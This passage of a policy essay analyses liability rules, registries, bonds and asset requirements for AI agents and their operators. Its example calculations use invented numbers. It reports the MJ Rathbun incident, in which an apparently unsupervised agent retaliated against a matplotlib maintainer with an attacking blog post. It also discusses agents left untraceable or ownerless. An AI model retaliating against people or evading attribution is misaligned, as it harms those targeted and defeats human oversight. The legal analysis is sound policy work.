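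Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. One worry is that jurors under such a rule might invent a little fault by a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In the last round, some participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault greatly changes the payment. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the relevant fault threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only about proportionate rules. Taken together, the rules made an outcome favourable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6.

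This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited. The participants answered alone and online, without lawyers, fellow jurors or real money at stake. For some individual rules, the results don't rule out an effect of more than ten percentage points.

### Laws and bills

Few laws yet settle whether the user, operator or developer should pay. The United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents as of 9 November 2026, according to Dickinson Wright.

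California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault. The law gives developers and users a modest reason to keep agents attributable and under control, because it removes an excuse that would be most plausible for an agent nobody controlled. It doesn't determine whether the user, the operator or the developer should pay.

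The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so victims of a defect need not prove that the maker was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. The directive gives makers a reason to build in safeguards and approval steps, but it gives much less reason for care to a company that grants a sound agent too many permissions. It covers only injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally, so PocketOS could not have claimed for its database.

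The broadest U.S. bill is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 and which went to the Judiciary Committee. It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of a product's design, which would help the victims of an agent like Alice's. It also covers financial injury, which negligence law often leaves out.

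The bill's "deployers" include both users and operators. They would be liable in the same way as developers only if they substantially modified the AI system or intentionally misused it. A user who ordered an agent to break into a gym's software would probably be liable this way. A company that gave a coding agent too broad an access token probably would not, since it was using the agent for its intended purpose. If the developer was before the court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the company from the case. Victims might still have a negligence claim under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The bill would give developers a strong incentive to make agents controllable but operators little reason to use the controls.

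The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A developer that thinks the bill may pass therefore already has some reason to be careful.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, was still pending in November. It covers only hacking and sets separate tests for operators and developers. According to MeriTalk, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Existing hacking law generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

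The developer test would encourage keeping agents attributable and under control in one important way. If developers were liable only for dangers they actually knew about, they could protect themselves by not testing their models. Making them liable also for dangers they "had reason to know" about removes most of that advantage.

MeriTalk describes the operator test as depending on whether the agent was reckless, so a court would have to judge the conduct of software. Hawley's own description, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". That would give users a more direct reason to keep their agents under control, because running an agent without limits or a working stop would itself be evidence of recklessness.

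A third proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties, like the stranger at the gym, to sue AI developers. Representative Lori Trahan was circulating a draft on 7 October 2026, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Because the act focuses on developers, it would probably do less to make users and operators keep their agents attributable and under control. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill on people's right to let agents act for them online, leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

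Some state proposals put still more liability on developers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, would treat the developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability along the chain. A Rhode Island bill would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model. By contrast, a law Colorado passed in May 2026 makes developers and deployers of automated decision systems share liability for unlawful discrimination according to their relative fault. It takes effect in January 2027.

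Singapore has not proposed a rule. Most of IMDA's group thought that ordinary contract and negligence law could handle many cases, though victims would struggle to prove them. The paper leaves open who should pay for acts that nobody could foresee. It suggests measures such as requiring record-keeping and creating legal presumptions that help victims prove their case. Both would give operators a reason to tether their agents, since an operator with good logs could show what its agent had done and on whose instructions.

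### Contracts that pass the bill on

Suppliers of AI systems can undo much of this in their contracts. Dickinson Wright describes new commercial terms from one of the largest AI companies, under which the business customer is "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. In IMDA's example, Company Y likewise warns Alice in its terms that the assistant may take unexpected actions and that she remains responsible for them. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the underlying model. The institute is campaigning for strict liability for developers, so it has reason to stress the problem. But IMDA's group, which included people from AI companies, raised much the same concern.

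A contract binds only the parties to it, so Company Y's terms alone cannot stop the cloud company from suing, though they may influence a court's view of whether Company Y owed anyone a duty of care. The terms also determine whether Company Y or its customers finally bear the cost, and a developer can require its customers to reimburse any damages it pays. In the invented example, if the contracts put the whole cost on the thousand companies, the companies tether their agents but the developer does not improve its training, so the yearly cost is $14,000 per agent instead of $10,000. The companies could avoid this by choosing a developer that accepts liability, but small customers rarely get to negotiate, and most can't tell which model is safer.

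Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act would bar developers from including terms in their contracts with deployers that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the product caused, and courts would not enforce such terms. The same would apply to the terms and conditions that users accept. The section would probably invalidate a clause that made the customer solely responsible for a defective model. It is less clear whether it would invalidate a customer's promise to reimburse the developer, since the developer would remain fully liable to the victim and would only recover the money afterwards. A court would have to decide whether such a promise limits the developer's liability unreasonably.

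If a developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the bill would make the deployer pay in its place, but would also let the deployer seek to recover the money and its legal costs from the developer. A claim against a bankrupt developer, or one that no court can reach, is worth little, so businesses would have a reason to buy agents from developers that they can find and that can pay.

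## Principals who cannot be found, and why liability can reward hiding

A principal whom nobody can identify pays nothing under any liability rule. The calculations so far have assumed that victims trace every harm to the company. In practice, their chance of doing so depends partly on whether the company gave its AI agent an identifier and kept logs before the harm occurred.

### The attribution probability

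The attribution probability, q, is the chance that somebody traces a harmful act to the principal and proves it. A strictly liable company then expects to pay

k + p·q·L

a year, where k is the cost of the tether, p the chance of harm and L its size. In the invented example, suppose victims trace 30% of the accidents that the untethered agent causes and 95% of those that the tethered agent causes, because the tethered agent carries an identifier and keeps logs.

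| | Untethered | Tethered |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tether | $0 | $4,000 |
| Expected harm to others | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Attribution probability | 30% | 95% |
| Damages the company expects to pay | $6,000 | $9,500 |
| Company's yearly cost | $6,000 | $13,500 |

The company saves $7,500 a year by leaving its agent untethered. With no liability it would save only $4,000, so strict liability that usually fails to reach the company discourages tethering more than no liability would.

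The $7,500 loss has two parts. First, a company that pays for only 30% of its accidents gains little from preventing them. If victims traced 30% of accidents with or without the tether, the tether would save the company $3,000 in damages and cost $4,000, a loss of $1,000. The other $6,500 is the extra damages the company would pay because the tether makes it easier to find after the accidents that still happen. The tether would save the company money only if victims could trace more than 67.5% of the untethered agent's accidents.

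The law professor Jennifer Arlen described this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), which considers companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. A company that monitors its employees deters some crimes but also uncovers evidence of others, for which it may be punished. If the second effect is large enough, the company does better by not monitoring them. An AI agent's logs create the same difficulty, since they help the company notice dangerous behavior and help a victim prove a claim.

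Arbel and colleagues expect even people with no bad intentions to prefer, other things being equal, agents whose actions are hard to trace back to them, because anyone who uses or builds AI agents risks liability and knows it. Hiding is also easy, since starting another copy of a model takes seconds, whereas a fraudster has to steal an identity or set up a shell company.

Liability might still lead a company to keep its agent under control while staying anonymous. Suppose $2,500 of the $4,000 pays for narrow permissions and a working way to stop the agent, which halve the harm without making it traceable, and the remaining $1,500 pays for the identifier and logs. A company that bought only the controls would pay $2,500 plus $3,000 in expected damages, or $5,500, which is less than either amount in the table.

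### The search for MJ Rathbun's operator

An incident in February 2026 showed how hard it can be to find the person behind an agent. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. As Willison (2026) recounts, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 February and lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

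The operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's account on The Shamblog, reports that the operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source program the gym user had also used, inside an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

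The isolation was a sensible precaution, meant to protect the operator's personal data by limiting what the agent could reach, but it also removed most of the links between the agent and a person. Good security can therefore make an agent harder to trace, and a court that treated every untraceable agent as a sign of bad faith would sometimes be wrong.

The operator barely supervised the agent. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. Shambaugh could not check any of this. He put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without its operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had written it or prompted it by hand.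 Whether the operator had directed or approved the attack would matter a great deal in an ordinary defamation case.

Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, because he did not want a witch hunt. A lawsuit might have uncovered more, since American courts let a victim sue an unnamed defendant and seek an order for a website's account records. But few people would pay lawyers to do this over one blog post, and the records might contain only a throwaway email address. The chance of identifying an agent's owner therefore probably rises with the size of the loss. The owner of an agent that does many small harms to different people may expect to pay almost nothing, even if the police would soon find the owner of an agent that shut down a hospital.

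Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it soon became inactive on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. If the operator did stop it, the agent was under somebody's control even though no victim could attribute it to a named person.

### Charging more for hidden harm

A court could offset a low chance of attribution by raising the damages. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that if an injurer sometimes escapes liability, total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of being found liable. An injurer found liable one time in four should pay four times the harm, and would then pay for the full harm on average.

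In the example, multiplying damages for untethered agents by 2.25 raises the untethered company's expected payments from $6,000 to $13,500, which equals the cost of tethering. Any higher multiple makes tethering cheaper. Polinsky and Shavell's rule gives a multiple of 3.33 (1 divided by 30%), which makes the company bear the full $20,000 of expected harm.

The higher damages must apply only to agents that are hard to trace. If courts multiplied everyone's damages by 2.25, the tethered company would pay $25,375 and the untethered one $13,500, so the tether would be an even worse bargain than before. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, the tethered company's damages would be multiplied by only about 1.05.

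The rule requires courts to estimate how often people like the defendant get caught, which is hard because nobody has a count of untraced accidents. A judge who guessed 50% instead of 30% would only double the damages, and the company would pay $12,000 and stay untethered. A fixed multiple in a statute would avoid the guesswork. American antitrust law already gives victims three times their loss, and that multiple would be enough to deter the company here.

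American judges have limited room to do this on their own. Punitive damages usually require malicious or reckless conduct, and omitting an identifier may not qualify. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A total of 3.33 times the harm is well within that limit. But if victims trace an agent only 5% of the time, the punitive part would have to be nineteen times the harm.

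Higher damages also increase the reward for hiding better. With a damages multiple of 3.33, a company that cut its attribution probability from 30% to 10% would save more than $13,000 a year. No multiple deters a principal who is sure of never being found.

Negligence liability avoids some of these problems, because a company that can prove its care has no reason to fear being found.

| Rule | Yearly cost if the company tethers | Yearly cost if it does not |
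|---|---|---|
| No liability | $4,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability | $13,500 | $6,000 |
| Strict liability, with 3.33 times the damages for untethered agents | $13,500 | $20,000 |
| Negligence, with tethering as due care | $4,000 | $6,000 |

This weakens the earlier case for strict liability. When victims trace few accidents, strict liability without a multiplier gives the company a reason to hide, while negligence still leads it to buy the tether, though only narrowly. If courts charged a careless company only for accidents that a tether would have prevented, it would expect to pay $3,000 and would leave the agent untethered. The expected payment would return to $6,000 if courts presumed, when logs are missing, that the carelessness caused the harm.

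Arlen considered a negligence rule, reduced penalties for companies that police themselves, and a legal privilege that stops the authorities from using what a company discovers about itself. A privilege for an AI agent's logs would encourage companies to keep them but would deny them to the victims who need them. In the example, a discount would have to cut the tethered company's damages to about a fifth before the tether paid for itself, and its victims would bear the rest of their losses.

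### Anonymous users and agents without owners

Some users will set out to be untraceable. Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers a crime in which the user is anonymous and his intent is unknown. The paper focuses mainly on agents that hire people through online labour platforms to do physical jobs. One such platform, RentAHuman, lets AI agents post jobs for people, and the paper describes its operation and funding as opaque. In February 2026 an agent there was looking for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to its user, David, at a door in Barcelona, but an agent working for a criminal could leave out the user's name.

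The police can then find only the person who did the errand, who may not have known it was part of a crime. The paper proposes strict liability for both users and these workers where the risk is common knowledge. Strict liability changes little for an anonymous user, because the difficulty is finding him. It might have more effect on workers, who would have a reason to refuse jobs from agents that do not identify their users. But it would also put the heaviest risk on people doing small jobs for little money.

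Other principals try to ensure that there is nobody to find. In 2021 the founders of bZeroX, a company behind software for trading cryptocurrencies with borrowed money, handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation, in which anyone who held a certain digital token could vote on how to run the software. One founder had told the company's followers that once the community owned everything, the founders could do nothing when regulators asked them to comply.

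In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the organisation, by then called Ooki DAO. Ooki DAO had no address where legal papers could be delivered, so the agency submitted them through the help box on its website and posted them in its online forum. A federal judge accepted this, and the agency also served the founders, who held tokens. The organisation never appeared in court. In June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

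The judgment suggests that courts will not accept a missing owner as a defence, but it was a default judgment, so nobody argued the other side at trial. The agency also knew who had founded the organisation before giving up control, an advantage that MJ Rathbun's victim lacked. If the founders had launched the software anonymously, the agency could still have obtained a judgment against the organisation, but it would have had much more trouble collecting from any person.

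An ownerless agent could also control a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could form an American limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. It is disputed whether courts would allow this. Arbel and colleagues report that another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime, though he worries that such companies would move to the countries with the weakest rules.

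A simple rule would treat whoever launched an agent as its owner until another identified person takes it over. Florida courts do something similar when they hold a man liable for a car because he never took his name off the title. The rule would remove any benefit of abandoning an agent, but only if someone can trace the launch to whoever was behind it.

### Checkpoints

The law could have inspectors check a sample of the agents that use banks, shops and other online services, and fine the owners of those without a valid identifier. Inspectors could issue these fines even if no one had been harmed, and without proving carelessness. The company in the example would register its agent if the yearly chance of a fine, multiplied by the amount of the fine, came to more than $7,500. With a 25% chance, any fine above $30,000 would be enough.

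Enforcers still need someone to fine, and they cannot find the owner of an agent that has no identifier. A service can respond by refusing the agent entry, which costs the owner money even if nobody learns his name. If access to banks and shops is worth more than $7,500 a year to the company that owns the agent, exclusion works as well as the fine.

The check can be quite simple. A website can quickly confirm an identifier but can't verify that the agent has narrow permissions and a working stop. This doesn't matter much in the example. Once the company has bought an identifier and logs and its attribution probability is 95%, liability gives it enough reason to buy the controls, which cost $2,500 and save $9,500 in expected damages.

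*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues, is one of the earliest detailed designs for such identifiers. Each instance of an AI system, such as a single running agent, would have its own ID, much as every aircraft has its own registration. Others could use the ID to look up information such as whether the system has a safety certificate, whom to investigate after an incident, and whom to contact to shut the system down. Chan and colleagues thought IDs would be most useful where AI systems handle money or contact real people, and they expected considerable demand from those who deal with such systems.

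### A register of algorithmic corporations

Arbel and colleagues are less confident that demand will be enough. They propose a legal structure called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It can own property, make contracts and be sued. An agent's action counts as the company's only if it carries a digital certificate identifying the company, and the company's owners must be identifiable people. This would provide the thin identity that the household in their 2030 example lacked.

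The agent that manages the company can issue limited passes, called tokens, to the agents working under it. One token might let an agent read the home network's settings but not change them, and another might allow purchases up to $100. Each action is marked with the token that authorised it, so an investigator can trace a harmful act back to the manager, the company and its owners. In the 2030 household, the assistant's copies and the agents they brought in would all have carried such tokens, and the trail would have remained after the agents shut down.

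The public part of the system is a register that lists each company, its owners and the keys needed to check its certificates. A bank dealing with an agent could confirm the agent's authority in milliseconds, much as a web browser confirms that a website is genuine. The register could also record the limits of each agent's authority, for example that it may commit the company to at most $10,000 and only until a certain date. A transaction beyond those limits would fail.

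Under this design, an A-corp also could not use the scope-of-employment defence for an agent that had acted with its certificate, because the law would recognise only the company as an actor. The company would be liable even for a subordinate agent's private scheme, so it would have a reason to issue narrow tokens. But an agent that acted without the certificate would leave no certificate trail, so a principal who wanted to hide would prefer to use that kind.

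Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why people will not adopt the system widely enough on their own:

- Victims of accidents do not choose whom they deal with. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to ask for a certificate.
- Some agents will present false credentials.
- Some customers and platforms want anonymity as well, such as a money launderer or the buyer of illegal goods.
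- Others would simply rather not know, since checking takes time and money and might drive away business.

The stranger in the gym class belongs to the first group. The gym's software company could have demanded an identifier, but it would have had little reason to go to that trouble to protect one customer's place in a queue.

They therefore want the law to require that agents doing anything economically significant be registered, and that the businesses they deal with check the registration. A business that failed to check might be liable along with the agent's owner, and anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. The duty on businesses matters most, because they have premises,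 licences and bank accounts, which makes them much easier to find than the owner of a hidden agent.

The United States may not be ready to require this much disclosure. It has moved towards less disclosure for ordinary companies, and since March 2025 the Treasury has exempted companies formed in the country from reporting their real owners. An A-corp's owners would have to disclose more than the owners of most other businesses. Agents also work across borders, and Arbel and colleagues concede that countries would eventually have to recognise one another's registers.

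### Senator Warner's registry

A bill before the US Senate would create a more modest registry. Senator Mark Warner released a draft of his AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. It was before the Senate's commerce committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. The bill mainly aims to promote competition, by requiring online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to let people use agents of their choice, including agents from small companies. *AI AGENT Act*, a one-page summary from Warner's office, describes a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents" at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency.

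The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require anyone who provides an agent to register with the FTC before the agent could use the access that the bill guarantees. This includes people who run an agent only for themselves, as the gym user did. A platform could turn away an agent whose provider had not registered, or one that repeatedly helped with fraud. The agent would have to record its actions as it worked. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent would then have the same duties. The FTC could remove providers that broke these rules from the register.

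These provisions would work as a checkpoint. In the example, the company would register if access to large platforms was worth enough to it, and CyberScoop describes the registry as a way for people to establish human ownership of agents. But the draft leaves several ways to remain hidden:

- Platforms may refuse unregistered agents but don't have to, whereas Arbel and colleagues would oblige businesses to check.
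- The registry would list providers, so a victim would still have to get from the provider to the user.
- Users could see the records on request but could also tell the agent to delete them, and the draft gives victims no right to see them.
- The bill does not deal with agents that operate a person's own web browser and appear to the platform as that person, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out.

The last gap is probably the most serious, because an owner could avoid registering just by letting the agent log in with his password. The bill would also not cover smaller sites, such as a gym's booking system.

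Registration would not make anyone liable to a stranger. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill does not address how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide the losses when an agent does something unauthorised. The FTC could impose penalties, but mostly for breaches of duties that the agent owes its user. The registry could raise the attribution probability, but the incentive to control agents would still have to come from general liability law or another bill.

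### Privacy and the cost of being found

A register that links people to everything their agents do could reveal a lot about them, since people will use agents to book medical appointments, look for jobs and write about politics. Arbel and colleagues respond to this concern by comparing the system to card payments. A shop can check that a card is valid without learning much about its holder, and the bank keeps the holder's identity confidential unless a court demands it. An agent's certificate would likewise show the other side which company the agent belonged to, without normally naming the owner.

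This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their proposal, under which owners must disclose their ownership and changes of ownership take effect only when publicly recorded, as they do for land. If anyone can look up a company's owner, a shop that sees the company's number can find the owner's name. The card model would require a confidential register that opens only after a legal process. Confidentiality would weaken liability very little, because the attribution probability depends on whether a victim can get the name after an accident, and nobody else needs it before then. But the authorities would still hold the names and could leak or misuse them, so people with good reason to fear their government could hardly rely on such a register.

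Warner's draft would put more of the burden on people who run their own agents, often to keep their data private. They would have to give their details to the FTC, while customers of a registered company would not appear on the FTC's list.

A study of Californian drivers suggests that people identify themselves more readily when they risk less by doing so. From January 2015, the state let immigrants without legal status apply for driving licences, and it issued more than 600,000 in the first year. *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety* (Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence, *PNAS*, 2017) compared counties by the share of drivers who obtained the new licences. Total and fatal accidents did not change measurably, but hit-and-run accidents fell by an estimated 7% to 10%, or about 4,000 in the year. The researchers' explanation is that drivers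 with a licence had less reason to fear deportation or the loss of their car if they stayed at the scene.

The licences raised the attribution probability but did not change the chance of harm. This helps victims, who could claim from a driver who stayed. The lack of change in harm is less encouraging for the idea that traceable people take more care, although one year may be too short to see a change, and these drivers may already have been as careful as others. The study also compares counties that differed in other ways, so the size of the effect is less certain than it would be in an experiment.

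The parallel with agents is limited. The drivers mainly feared consequences other than damages, and the state could remove those while keeping the duty to pay. The company in the example hides to avoid the damages themselves. A confidential register would reduce the other drawbacks of being identified, such as publicity and loss of privacy, which may matter more to individuals such as MJ Rathbun's operator than to companies.

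The law can also punish hiding directly, as it does with drivers. Leaving the scene of an accident is an offence even for a driver who did not cause it. A similar duty for AI agents would require principals who learn that their agent has harmed someone to identify themselves to the victim or an authority. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the attack on Shambaugh within days and would have had to give a name. The duty would not affect a principal who never checks what the agent does, so it would work best alongside a duty to keep and read logs.

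Arbel and colleagues would also encourage registration by giving A-corp owners limited liability, so that they would normally risk only what they had invested. In the example, an owner who invested $5,000 would be easy to find after a $1,000,000 accident but would normally lose no more than the $5,000.

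## Principals who cannot pay

Economists call people judgment-proof when they have too few assets to pay the damages they would owe. An owner who can lose only the $5,000 he put into a company is in nearly the same position. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone who has $30,000. An accident that costs other people $100,000 is no worse for him than one that costs them $30,000, because he loses everything he has either way. He therefore takes only as much care as the smaller accident would justify.

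For an AI agent's principal, this means replacing the harm, L, with the principal's assets, A, whenever the assets are smaller. A strictly liable principal whom victims can always trace expects to pay

k + p·min(L, A)

a year, where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose the company in the invented example has only $200,000. A 2% chance of losing that is worth $4,000 a year. With the tether the chance is 1%, worth $2,000, but the tether itself costs $4,000, so the company would pay $6,000. It leaves the agent untethered.

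| Company's assets | Yearly cost untethered | Yearly cost tethered | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $100 | $4,050 | Leaves the agent untethered |
| $200,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | Leaves the agent untethered |
| $500,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | Tethers |
| $1,000,000 or more | $20,000 | $14,000 | Tethers |

Only a company that could lose more than $400,000 buys the tether, as with a legal limit on damages. In Shavell's model, injurers can choose any level of care, so care increases gradually with wealth, but the poorest still take none.

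A poor company also has too little reason to switch off an agent that isn't worth running. The company with $200,000 expects to pay $4,000 a year in damages for an agent that does $20,000 a year of expected harm. If the agent earns the company $5,000 a year, the company keeps it running, although the expected harm exceeds those earnings by $15,000.

Negligence liability gives companies that cannot pay in full somewhat more reason to tether their agents than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a company with $300,000 would leave its agent untethered, because its expected cost is $6,000 without a tether and $7,000 with one. If courts treat tethering as due care, the tethered company owes nothing for accidents and pays only the $4,000 for the tether, so it buys one. Any company with more than $200,000 would do the same. This advantage disappears if courts charge careless companies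 only for the accidents that a tether would have prevented, because the threshold is then $400,000, as it is under strict liability.

Multiplying damages is the remedy for principals who hide, but it does not work on principals who are poor. A company with $200,000 loses the same $200,000 whether it owes $1,000,000 or $3,330,000. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, and propose separating the terms, though a principal can be both. At the earlier tracing rates of 30% without the tether and 95% with it, the company with $200,000 pays $1,200 a year untethered and $5,900 tethered.

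### Making a company poor on purpose

A rich principal can choose to be judgment-proof. Suppose a company with $10 million runs fifty agents. If it owns them directly, it tethers all of them and expects to pay $14,000 for each, or $700,000 a year. It could instead set up fifty subsidiaries, give each one an agent and $5,000, and collect the profits every month so that no subsidiary held more than that. Limited liability would cap the company's loss from each untethered agent at $5,000, with an expected loss of $100 a year. If each subsidiary cost $500 a year to maintain, the total would be $30,000 a year. The expected harm to strangers would rise from $500,000 to $1,000,000 a year, and they could expect to recover about $5,000 of it.

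Banks and customers could refuse to deal with a company like this unless its parent guaranteed its debts, but strangers could not protect themselves this way.

A company can also keep its assets from accident victims by borrowing against them. A lender with security over a company's property is normally paid from that property before accident victims are, so a company with $10 million of equipment and $10 million of debt secured on it has almost nothing to lose in a lawsuit. Some economists would put victims ahead of secured lenders, so that lenders have a reason to check a borrower's safety before lending.

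In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tested whether companies avoided liability by moving dangerous work into small firms that could fail before claims arrived. If so, the number of small firms should have grown faster in industries where workers were more exposed to hazards such as carcinogens, which can cause disease and lawsuits decades later. From a comparison of industries, they estimated that the wish to avoid liability raised the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

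The study counts firms but has no data on why people formed them. Hazardous industries may have gained small firms for other reasons, for example because regulators inspected small workplaces less often. The result is still consistent with the incentive. An agent business is also much easier to split up than a chemical business, which has to divide its plants and staff.

### Looking behind the company

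Courts can hold shareholders liable for their company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They do so when the owners have abused the company, for instance by mixing its money with their own, ignoring corporate formalities, or giving it far too little money for the business it runs.

Underfunding a company is often not enough on its own to make its owners personally liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which the defendant, Carlton, held shares. Each company owned only two cabs and carried the minimum insurance the law required, $10,000. New York's highest court held that the complaint did not justify making Carlton pay personally, and said that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. California's highest court was stricter in *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), where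 a girl had drowned in a swimming pool run by a company with no real assets. It said that owners who take an active part in running a company are personally liable if they fund it inadequately.

Robert Thompson's 1991 survey of about 1,600 American cases found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40% of them, including 42% of contract cases but only 31% of cases about injuries and other wrongs, although accident victims had no chance to ask for a guarantee. Lawyers bring only the cases they think they might win, so an ordinary shareholder's chance of being held liable is much lower than these rates. If the parent of the fifty subsidiaries thought a court would pierce the veil 31% of the time, each agent would put about $310,000 at risk on average, which is below the $400,000 at which the tether pays for itself.

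Limited liability does not protect people from claims over their own carelessness. An engineer who gave an agent unlimited permissions, or a director who told her to, might be personally liable to the victim. But the victim would have to prove negligence, and the engineer may own too little to cover the damages.

Legislators could also require companies to hold a minimum amount of money. Shavell found in 1986 that American states typically required none, and that some had repealed minimums of between $200 and $1,000. Germany requires €25,000 for its ordinary private company, which would still not change the decision of the company in the example. The requirement would also have to grow with the number of agents. A company with $1,000,000 could pay for one accident, but if it ran fifty untethered agents, it would expect one every year.

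Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that a minimum asset requirement usefully excludes the people who take the least care, but also excludes some who ought to be allowed in. A two-person firm with $50,000 in assets might earn $30,000 a year from an agent that does $20,000 of expected harm. Society gains overall if the firm runs the agent, but a rule requiring $400,000 in assets would stop it. For this reason, the best minimum in Shavell's model is always less than the harm that could occur, and in some circumstances it is zero.

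### A fund for the agent

Roman law allowed a master to cap what he could lose through a slave's business. Slaves had no legal personality and nobody could usefully sue them, but a master could give a slave a fund (*peculium*) to trade with. According to *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), the master was liable up to the value of the fund for dealings connected with it, and without limit if the slave had acted on his direct orders.

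An AI agent could have a similar fund. Its principal would set aside money that victims could collect, and would owe more only for harm he had ordered. In the example, the company would buy the tether only if the fund exceeded $400,000. A smaller fund would work like a thinly funded subsidiary, the modern equivalent.

The Romans faced some of the same abuses. A master who fraudulently took money out of the slave's fund remained liable for what he had taken. But he could first deduct whatever the slave owed him, which put him ahead of other creditors, much as a parent company can be if it makes a secured loan to its subsidiary.

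The *peculium* also dealt with contracts, and people contracting with a slave could ask about his fund before giving him credit. For theft or damage by a slave, the master generally had to pay the victim or hand over the slave. A master who handed over a slave lost something valuable, but an AI agent's owner could hand over the agent and start another copy the same day. Limiting liability in this way would therefore give the owner no reason to take care.

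### Bonds for Texas oil wells

Another approach is to make sure that the money will be there if a principal owes damages. The United States already does this in some dangerous industries. Boyd describes rules that require owners of waste landfills and underground fuel tanks to show in advance that they could pay for a leak. The Environmental Protection Agency lets tank owners show this by passing a financial test or by having a guarantee, insurance, a letter of credit, a trust fund, a surety bond or membership of a state fund (EPA 2014). With a surety bond, a bond company promises to pay if the owner does not, and may then recover the money from the owner. Bond companies therefore try to avoid customers who look careless or close to bankruptcy.

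Texas extended this kind of requirement to its oil and gas producers in 2001. Before then, small producers could go bankrupt and leave their old wells to the state, which had to plug them to keep oil and salt water out of the groundwater. Under the new system, a producer could meet the requirement with a bond of $25,000 if it had up to ten wells, rising to $250,000 for a hundred or more. According to the American Economic Association, the price of a bond depended on the driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

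*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the state's administrative records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small firms' environmental results improved substantially and their production fell. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and some expensive production that may have done more harm than good stopped. An earlier draft reported that about 6% of producers, most of them small, left the market immediately.

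So part of the improvement came from replacing the firms that could not pay. A similar rule for AI agents might shift their operation from hobbyists and start-ups to large companies, which would probably be easier to find, sue and supervise. The rule would also make it harder for people to run their own agents, and customers might have fewer companies to choose from.

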